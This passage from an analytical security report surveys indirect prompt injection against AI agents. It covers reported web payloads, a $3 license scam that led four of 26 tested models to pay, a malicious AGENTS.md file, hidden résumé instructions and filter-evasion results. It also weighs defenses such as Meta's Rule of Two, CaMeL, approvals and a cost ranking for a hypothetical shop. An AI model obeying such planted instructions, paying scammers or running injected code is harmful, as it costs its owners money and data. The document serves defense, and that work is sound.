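Forcepoint, another security company, published the results of its own search in the same week. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the search found ten payloads, meaning separate pieces of attack text. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes three of them. One contained a complete PayPal transaction with step-by-step instructions for an agent that can make payments, and another directed payments to a donation link. The third seemed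 to be a harmless test, spread widely, possibly to learn which AI systems would respond. Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites and took this as a sign of organized tooling. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

In March 2026, Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* listed 22 ways that attackers had worded or hidden messages to AI on real websites. That number doesn't measure how many attackers or victims there were. One page selling "military glasses" contained 24 attempts to get the same message to an AI system that screens advertisements. Other pages contained instructions for agents to buy a subscription or delete a database. Unit 42 says attackers are actively using the method, but it knows of no confirmed case of an attacker fooling an ad-checking system in use. A simple search for instructions to AI also finds many innocent pages, such as Unit 42's own article,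 which opens by asking AI agents not to follow the commands it discusses.

The closest match to the fake lamp supplier is a scam that Zscaler, which also sells security products, described in July 2026 in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. Mascellino's news story about it has the same title. The scammers set up a page that looked like software documentation and pushed it up the search results. Hidden text claimed that buying a $3 license would make a programmer's error message go away, and gave a link to pay by card. The page could also send the equivalent amount in cryptocurrency to the scammers' wallet.

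Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, then had it visit the page once with each of 26 models running it. The agent paid with four of the models (15%), in a closed environment without real money. The share of agents in use that would pay may differ, because some models are far more popular than others and most owners would presumably set a limit.

On a second site, hidden text presented a copy of the cryptocurrency service DeBank as the real one. No model treated the copy as real when the genuine site was available for comparison. When it wasn't, GPT-5.4 did so in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another. An agent that compares sources may therefore be much harder to fool than one that reads a single page.

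The $3 page also offered its useless license to human visitors, so it was an ordinary scam that took little extra work to aim at agents with hidden text. A thousand victims would meet this reference's threshold for a wave, even though they would lose only $3,000 in total at $3 each. The scammers would need more than 33 million payments to reach the $100 million threshold.

### Thefts from agents that can pay

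The scammers' wallet had received payments when Zscaler checked it, but they were larger than the page asked for, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier attacks. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, still claims that the two campaigns caused financial losses. Zscaler's report doesn't show that any agent's owner lost money, so the entry shouldn't count as a theft.

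Agents with cryptocurrency wallets are a natural first target because a thief can spend the money immediately. The agent Freysa paid out $47,000 in a game, but that doesn't count as a theft by indirect injection because the winner typed his messages directly to the agent.

The security company Rescana mentions a LinkedIn post titled "Morse Code Tricked AI Agents into Wiring $175K in Crypto" in an alert about Zscaler's findings. If the title is accurate, the payment was much larger than any in Zscaler's test. But the title doesn't establish whose money it was, whether the owner got it back or how the message reached the agents. If someone sent the message to them directly, the attack wasn't an indirect injection. The blockchain record of the payment and the agents' logs could settle these questions.

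The theft described in the post is not yet confirmed, but it is worth following up. Even if every detail is correct, it would take more than 570 losses of that size within 90 days to reach $100 million.

### Instruction files, error messages and résumés

Some planted text works because of where the agent finds it. Programmers often put a file called AGENTS.md in a project folder to tell coding agents how to work there, and the agents follow it by design. In October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported such a file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the file looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions to install a malicious package and send off session tokens. The company says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage.

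The researchers reproduced the attack on OpenAI's Codex and on Claude Code. They couldn't determine how the file had reached the computer, but they assume that a website made the browser download it without asking. The classification depends on where the file came from. If it came from a website, the case is a prompt injection, even though a malicious package was involved, because the agent came across the text and the customer had installed nothing. If malware put it there, the computer was compromised before the agent read anything.

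A malicious file in the Downloads folder can only affect people who start a coding agent there, and they may be few. The same kind of file can also arrive with a software project copied from the internet, and people routinely start agents in project folders.

Planted text can also come from a well-known company. In December 2026, a developer noticed that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool was returning strange errors to his agent. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a 7,153-byte block of English text with a request for the user's login name, email and internet address, as well as the agent's current task, instructions and available tools.

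Alibaba Cloud called this a measure against suspected automated abuse and said it would no longer send such requests as prompts. The developer gave up none of the information, and there is no evidence that any other agent did. One other user tried to reproduce the errors and couldn't. The episode still undermines the common advice to let agents read only trusted sources, because the text came from a genuine service over a properly secured connection.

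Job applications account for by far the most cases. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 real résumés from the recruiting company hireEZ. By comparing what a person would see on the page with what a program extracts from the file, it found hidden text in about 1% of them, roughly 2,000. Typical tricks were tiny letters and text in the background color.

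More than 90% of these applicants had hidden only keywords or made-up experience, with no instruction to the model. Applicants could use hidden keywords against ordinary search software long before language models read résumés. Under the definition used here, at most about 200 of the résumés, or one in a thousand, clearly contain a prompt injection. *ResumeShield* (2026) notes that made-up qualifications can work more reliably than instructions, because many systems sort a résumé into fields before a model scores it. Forged data had a similar advantage over commands in the tests by Choi and colleagues.

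The advantage also shrinks as more people use the trick. *ResumeShield* cites experiments in which hidden self-promotion helped an applicant when almost no one else used it, but stopped helping once it was widespread. A criminal who steals from agents doesn't face this problem in the same way, because a refund from one shop doesn't reduce the refund from another. The most harm a résumé does is also something like a wasted interview, so thousands more cases would do little to help predict when injection will start to cost companies serious money.

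### Why success in tests hasn't led to large losses

Part of the gap between tests and losses comes from which success rates are cited. The highest rates in the competition, such as 53% for the model Qwen3 VL, are for attacks that had already worked on at least one model. Only 3.2% of all attempts succeeded.

But even a low rate would be enough for a mass attack if agents read enough email. Suppose agents read a fifth of the email that shops receive, the models follow the hidden instructions 0.5% of the time, and half of the resulting tool calls go through. An attacker could then reach 1,000 victims with two million emails, far fewer than the 350 million in the spam campaign that Herley analyzed. If agents read only one email in a thousand, the attacker would need 400 million. Resistant models alone therefore can't explain the lack of large losses.

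Attackers' lack of context explains some of it. If this were the main obstacle, successful attacks should appear first where outsiders can see what an agent is working on. Open-source software is one such place, because anyone can read the code and bug reports, and many programmers use the same few agents. The AGENTS.md file fits that pattern, though one case isn't much evidence. The $3 license scam doesn't fit, because the attacker needed no inside knowledge. The page itself gave a reason to pay, which four models accepted.

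It is also likely that few agents can make payments without approval. Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 62% of organizations were experimenting with agents, but organizations usually don't let experimental agents spend money. An attacker earns nothing by forging payment instructions for an agent that can't pay. This can only be part of the explanation, because many coding agents can read login keys, which thieves can sell, as the skills.sh attackers knew.

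The skills.sh case also shows why criminals might prefer to put malicious instructions in skills rather than on web pages. An instruction in a skill has the same standing as the developer's own, whereas developers have worked to make models ignore instructions on web pages. A convincing malicious instruction will therefore usually achieve more in a skill. Criminals could also take model keys from open servers without writing any instructions. Google makes a similar argument about effort and reward, saying that injection used to seem exotic and difficult, and that the AI systems it fooled often couldn't reliably do what the attacker wanted.

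The text planted on websites is mostly crude because attackers have easier alternatives. That doesn't fully explain why it has caused no confirmed losses, since the scammers behind the $3 page had already done the work.

Perhaps victims have suffered losses without recognizing the cause. The competition's results allow a rough check. When Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out a harmful action, it passed the test for hiding the action only about half the time, even though participants were trying to make it pass. Claude Opus 4.5 passed about a quarter of the time. If attackers had tricked 1,000 agents that behave like Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 470 final answers would have failed the test, many of them by showing the owner that something was wrong. If one in twenty of those 470 owners noticed and said so publicly, there would be about 23 reports.

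Security companies would want to publicize the first attacks, because a real victim would help sell their products, so a large, unreported wave of payment fraud seems unlikely. Unreported thefts of keys or documents are more plausible, because the victim still has the originals and investigators may record the case as a stolen account.

Most of the gap probably exists because attackers have easier options and few agents can make payments. Attackers also lack information about what companies' agents can do, which makes tailored attacks harder. This may not change, since companies have no reason to publish that information. The shortage of agents that can make payments will end if companies decide that approving every purchase takes too much time.

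### The case that injection is only late

The case for a later wave rests partly on signs that attackers are preparing. Somebody spread a test message across many sites, the scammers in Zscaler's report ran ten code repositories that led to similar pages, and the amount of malicious text in Google's scans is growing. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. On Macs, the first advertised malware kit came eleven months before the first big wave. The same delay would put a wave of injections in July 2027, though a single precedent is a poor basis for a date.

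Two results from the tests support this view. In the competition, the number of successful attacks kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the participants hadn't run out of ideas after three weeks. Researchers also found that forged data still got through after defenders learned to stop planted commands. Criminals have so far had little reason to put in comparable effort. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and sophisticated, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can use agents to reduce their costs.

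There are good reasons for doubt. Models have quickly become more resistant, and each new generation makes criminals' collections of working prompt injections less useful. People have also been predicting a prompt injection disaster for years, as Willison admits he has. And criminals may keep doing well enough with poisoned skills and stolen keys that they never need to perfect anything harder.

"Late" also needs a limit, or any number of quiet years could be explained as a delay. The most informative figure would be the number of agents that read text from strangers and can pay without approval. If only a few thousand existed at the end of 2027, a lack of large thefts by then would be weak evidence about injection, because even a successful campaign would have had few targets. But if thefts were still rare with millions of these agents in use, the models and the limits placed on them would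 be preventing more attacks than the tests suggest.

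## Deciding what to protect first

A company that runs agents has to choose its defenses before anyone knows which kind of attack will come first. Some defenses limit the damage from nearly every kind, so it makes sense to start with those and use a forecast only to prioritize the rest.

### From a list of agents to a recovery plan

Evoke Security (2025), Rebholz's company, advises starting with an inventory of data sources, agents, models and tools, including what each agent has the authority to do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends working out the most serious action an agent can complete before another person or system has to make a decision. For example, if the lamp shop limits each refund to $500 but sets no daily limit, an agent that issues a refund every ten seconds for eight hours can pay out $1.44 million. With a daily limit of $1,000, it could pay out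 no more than that.

The whole job could go roughly in this order:

| Measure | What it helps against | Cost in usefulness | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| List agents and their authority | Nothing by itself, but the other measures depend on it | None, apart from the work | An agent finds a key that nobody listed, as at PocketOS |
| Cut authority | All attacks, and mistakes | The agent hands some tasks back to people | Several harmless permissions add up to a harmful one |
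| Replace lasting keys with short-lived ones | Stolen keys, poisoned packages | Long jobs stop when a key expires | The thief uses the key at once |
| Pin and review components | Poisoned packages, skills and MCP servers | New features and security fixes arrive late | The pinned version was already malicious, or it gets its instructions from an outside page |
| Require approval for irreversible actions | Prompt injection, malicious skills, mistakes | Delays, and employees' time | People approve without reading |
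| Record tool calls | Long attacks, and disputes about the cause | Little, but the records contain private data | Nobody looks until the money is gone |
| Prepare to revoke access and restore data | Destroyed data, and intruders who stay | Time for drills, and the price of backups | Nobody can take back copied data |

Security Research Labs, which tests companies' systems, also deals with configuration and login keys before prompt injection. It sells this work, but the order is sensible because a key with more permissions than it needs increases the loss from every kind of attack.

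Limiting an agent's authority takes more than a spending limit. OpenAI describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse. The agent might pay for the renewal because the vendor and amount are within its limits, even though nobody authorized it to enter into a new contract. Allowing it to pay only invoices with a matching order would prevent this.

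Short-lived keys help most when a thief stores or sells keys before anyone uses them. They would do little against the machine in Tokyo that tried stolen AWS credentials after ten seconds. The malware in Microsoft's agent-framework could also request new credentials, so expiry wouldn't have stopped it while it was on the computer.

Revoking an attacker's access can be hard. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes a demonstration of how a hijacked browser agent could share every file in a user's Google Drive with the attacker. The attacker would keep this access even if the user changed the password and ended all sessions. Somebody has to find and remove the shares, which is much easier with a record of what the agent did.

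### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test for deciding how much authority to cut. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes text from sources that the user can't trust.
- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

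If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't work without supervision, for example by a person who approves its actions.

Meta gives the example of a mail assistant with all three properties. A spam email could instruct it to forward the whole inbox, but removing any one of the properties would stop the attack. The assistant could read only mail from trusted senders, work without private data, or have a person check each draft before it goes to an untrusted recipient. An agent can also change its properties during a session. It might search the web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

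Meta's rule is stricter than Willison's test for data theft. The refund agent without secrets passes Willison's test but breaks Meta's rule, because it reads strangers' mail, has access to the shop's payment account and can move money out of it.

However, the rule treats an agent that can refund $50 the same as one that can refund $50,000. It also applies only within a single session, but an agent that saves notes may carry a stranger's text into the next one. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against mistakes or excessive privileges, and Evoke Security calls it a good starting point but not enough. An agent that reads only trusted text complies with the rule, but a poisoned package could still copy its keys, and a thief could still log in as its owner.

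### What injection filters stop

A company that wants to keep all three properties may buy an injection filter, usually a small model that reads incoming text and blocks whatever looks like a malicious instruction. Filters often do very well in published tests, but many of those tests use a fixed set of attacks, while a real attacker can rewrite a text that gets blocked.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defenses, including four filters, against attackers who adapt. A program that kept rewriting its attacks got past three of the filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. The program could see how confident each filter was that a text was malicious, which a real attacker normally can't. In a selection of scenarios, the program succeeded in 69%, while the more than 500 people in a contest together succeeded in all of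 them.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker less information. A language model wrote six new versions of each attack. The only feedback it got was how often the agent had obeyed, which a thief could work out by counting the payments that arrive. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini without a defense, the attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time. The PIGuard defense stopped all of the benchmark's standard attacks, but 28.0% of the rewritten ones still succeeded. When the agent ran Gemini 2.5 Flash instead, 4.6% of the rewritten attacks got past PIGuard and succeeded.

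PIGuard prevented many attacks, but it also removed harmless text that agents needed. PIGuard and another filter, ProtectAI, reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half. That is a large loss for a shop that relies on its agent to answer mail.

The filters did worst when users let the text decide what the agent should do, for example by asking it to complete every task on an online to-do list. An attacker can then write the malicious instruction as an ordinary item on the list. With PIGuard, 54.2% of the rewritten attacks on such tasks succeeded, compared with 17.3% when the user specified the action and all its details. More precise requests therefore reduce the risk without new software, but the user has to do more of the work.

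Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. Most of the planted text researchers have found on websites is crude, so a filter may stop much of it today. Filters would stop less if criminals could buy attacks already tested against the popular ones.

### Keeping strangers' text out of the plan

Some defenses don't need to recognize malicious text, because they limit what it can make an agent do. One of these is CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, explains that CaMeL develops an idea of Willison's and divides the work between two models. In the lamp shop, it would work like this:

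1. A model that sees only the owner's request writes a short program, which contains every tool call the task might need.
2. The program fetches the customer's mail. A second model, which has no tools, reads the mail and extracts facts such as the order number.
3. The software that runs the program labels each fact with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against the owner's rules. One rule might forbid refunds to a card number that came from a mail.

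The hidden line about a $500 refund never reaches the model that plans the actions. It could still get the second model to report that a lamp was lost, which would trigger a refund the program already allowed for.

Sources disagree about how much this reduces agents' usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in a standard test, AgentDojo, with comparable task performance. Ma and colleagues also found CaMeL the most effective of ten defenses overall, but it reduced usefulness the most on four of their five models. Two other designs that restrict agents' actions, Progent and ROPE, reduced usefulness by at most seven percentage points. Four of the six people who wrote *AutoDojo* also developed ROPE, so an independent test of ROPE would be more convincing.

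CaMeL's protection can fail when agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) describes a test of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, that were asked to send a colleague a summary of job applications. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent didn't obey the instruction but included it in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as trusted and sent the email.

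The multi-CaMeL defense passes instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. However, the attacks weren't adapted to the defense, and with no successes in 949 attempts per model, the true rate for each model could still be as high as 0.4%.

On AssetOpsBench, a separate set of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the share that agents completed by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average. GPT-5.5, one of the strongest models, had resisted every attack without any CaMeL protection, so it completed fewer tasks with no measured gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might succeed.

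None of this helps against a thief who logs in as the owner, because CaMeL trusts requests from the owner's account. A malicious skill would probably get through too, because CaMeL also trusts the skill's text.

### Approvals and late warnings

A person can also check an agent's actions, but has to do so before the agent acts. In October 2026, the security company Salt Labs described a case in which the check came too late, involving Manus, an agent that people can connect to their Gmail accounts.

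TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that the researchers first sent an email with a hidden instruction. Manus identified it as malicious and told the user, but the researchers noticed that Manus had tried to follow the instruction until a security mechanism interrupted it. They then disguised their text in various ways and succeeded with JSFuck, a way of writing JavaScript code with very few different characters. While trying to decode the email, Manus ran the code on a server and warned the user only afterwards.

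The code was harmless, and Salt Labs says the attack no longer works. If the code had copied a file, the user could have changed some passwords after the warning but couldn't have got the file back. In the lamp shop, a warning an hour after a payment might still be in time to stop a bank transfer, but it would almost certainly be too late to stop a cryptocurrency payment.

Monitoring may not produce any warning. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, Tenet Security used a fake bug report to hijack coding assistants, and defenders can't detect the attack because the agents use access they already have. That is probably too pessimistic, because a record of tool calls would still show data going to an unfamiliar address, though somebody would have to read it in time.

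Approval fatigue is a different problem, in which people get so many requests that they stop reading them. Meta says its rule can fail when users blindly confirm warnings. Suppose the lamp shop's agent asks for approval nine times a day and four requests a year are malicious. The owner then sees more than 800 genuine requests for every malicious one and has little reason to keep reading closely. Even one careful look may not be enough. Grigorev saw his agent's plan before it deleted his database and let it continue because the plan sounded logical.

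Fewer and clearer requests should help. The owner could review only refunds to a card that wasn't used for the order. The request should show both card numbers, not just the agent's explanation, which the attacker may have influenced. A company can measure approval fatigue by adding fake malicious requests and counting how many its employees approve.

Software can also skip the approval. Debian's *CVE-2026-57495* describes a flaw in older versions of AgenticMail, which gives agents their own email addresses. Any outside email to a certain inbox could restart the owner's Claude Code session with the attacker's text in the prompt and permission checks switched off, so even a careful owner would have had no requests to review.

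### Three measures for the lamp shop

Suppose the lamp shop has already cut its agent's authority. The agent can answer support mail, open one folder of customer files and issue refunds of up to $500. The owner wants to know which measure to pay for next. All the figures in this example are assumptions, and they cover one year. The expected losses without further protection are:

| Attack | How often | Loss per case | Expected loss |
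|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 400 malicious mails reach the agent, it obeys 2%, and half of those tool calls go through | $500 | $2,000 |
| Stolen key or account | 5% chance | $40,000 | $2,000 |
| Poisoned component | 2% chance | $60,000 | $1,200 |

Stolen accounts and poisoned components cost more per case because an attacker with the owner's login or the shop's keys can bypass the refund tool and its limit.

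Short-lived keys cost $600 and prevent 60% of the losses from stolen keys and accounts and 25% of those from poisoned components. Pinning and reviewing components costs $400 and prevents 70% of the losses from poisoned components. Having a person approve emails with attachments and refunds to new cards costs about $800 a year, assuming nine requests a day that take half a minute each at $30 an hour. It prevents 80% of the losses from prompt injection but none from stolen accounts, because a thief with the owner's account can approve his own requests.

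| Measure | Cost | Loss avoided | Avoided per dollar | Avoided per dollar if the agent obeys 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived keys | $600 | $1,500 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Pinned components | $400 | $840 | $2.10 | $2.10 |
| Approval | $800 | $1,600 | $2.00 | $4.00 |

If injection success doubles, approval moves from last place to first. It ranks first once the agent obeys more than 2.5% of the malicious mails. The choice of model could easily change the success rate by more than a factor of two. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, the success rate of attacks on agents without CaMeL ranged from 0% with GPT-5.5 to 36.1% with GPT-4.1. If the shop's agent obeyed only 0.5% of the mails, each dollar spent on approval would save only 50 cents.

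Approval fatigue could cancel the effect of the doubling. If the owner catches only 30% of the malicious requests instead of 80%, each dollar spent on approval saves $1.50 even when the agent obeys 4% of the mails, so approval ranks last again.

The ranking can also change after the first purchase, because the measures overlap. Once short-lived keys prevent a quarter of the losses from poisoned components, $900 of those losses remain. Pinning would prevent $630 of the remainder, or $1.58 per dollar spent, so approval should come second even at the original 2%.

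Averages also hide how bad the worst case is. A small shop could survive four bad refunds but might not survive a $60,000 loss. Its owner could reasonably pin components first, even though this saves less per dollar on average.

### When to change the order

Agents gaining access to more money would be a reason to move protection against injection up the list. TechRadar cites a 2026 report by Menlo in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 20% to financial accounts. If the second figure approaches the first, more malicious emails will reach agents that can make payments. A company can also create this risk itself. If the lamp shop raises its refund limit from $500 to $1,000 and attackers make full use of it, the expected loss from injection doubles, just as it would if the agent obeyed injected instructions twice as often.

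Criminals are already developing injection kits, and the open sale of these kits would be another reason to reconsider what to protect first. In the lamp shop example, a kit that raised the share of malicious emails the agent obeys from 2% to just over 2.5% would be enough to put approval first. A company that relies on a filter should test the filter against the kit's wording as soon as it can get a copy.

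Confirmed losses deserve more weight than demonstrations, but a single theft may be luck. Thefts that used the same wording against several unrelated companies would show that the method works repeatedly. Similarly, evidence that many people had lost their keys to the copied skills on skills.sh would be a reason to pin and review components sooner.

Attackers also change their methods when a defense works. When a filter blocked obvious instructions, the attacking model in *AutoDojo* could rewrite them as ordinary data. After Binance shut the intruders out of one engineer's computer in June, they came back through a colleague's in September. But a thief who emails thousands of shops has no reason to find another way into the one that requires approval, because he can make money from the others. Companies that attackers chose deliberately therefore have more reason to expect a second attempt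 by another route.

Such a company should include losses through stolen accounts in its ranking. If they cancelled half of the $1,600 that approval saves, approval would save only $1 for each dollar spent on it. A daily limit on the agent's payment key would keep more of its value, provided the payment company enforces it, because the limit would apply to anyone using the key, including a hijacked agent, malware in a package or a thief who had copied the key.
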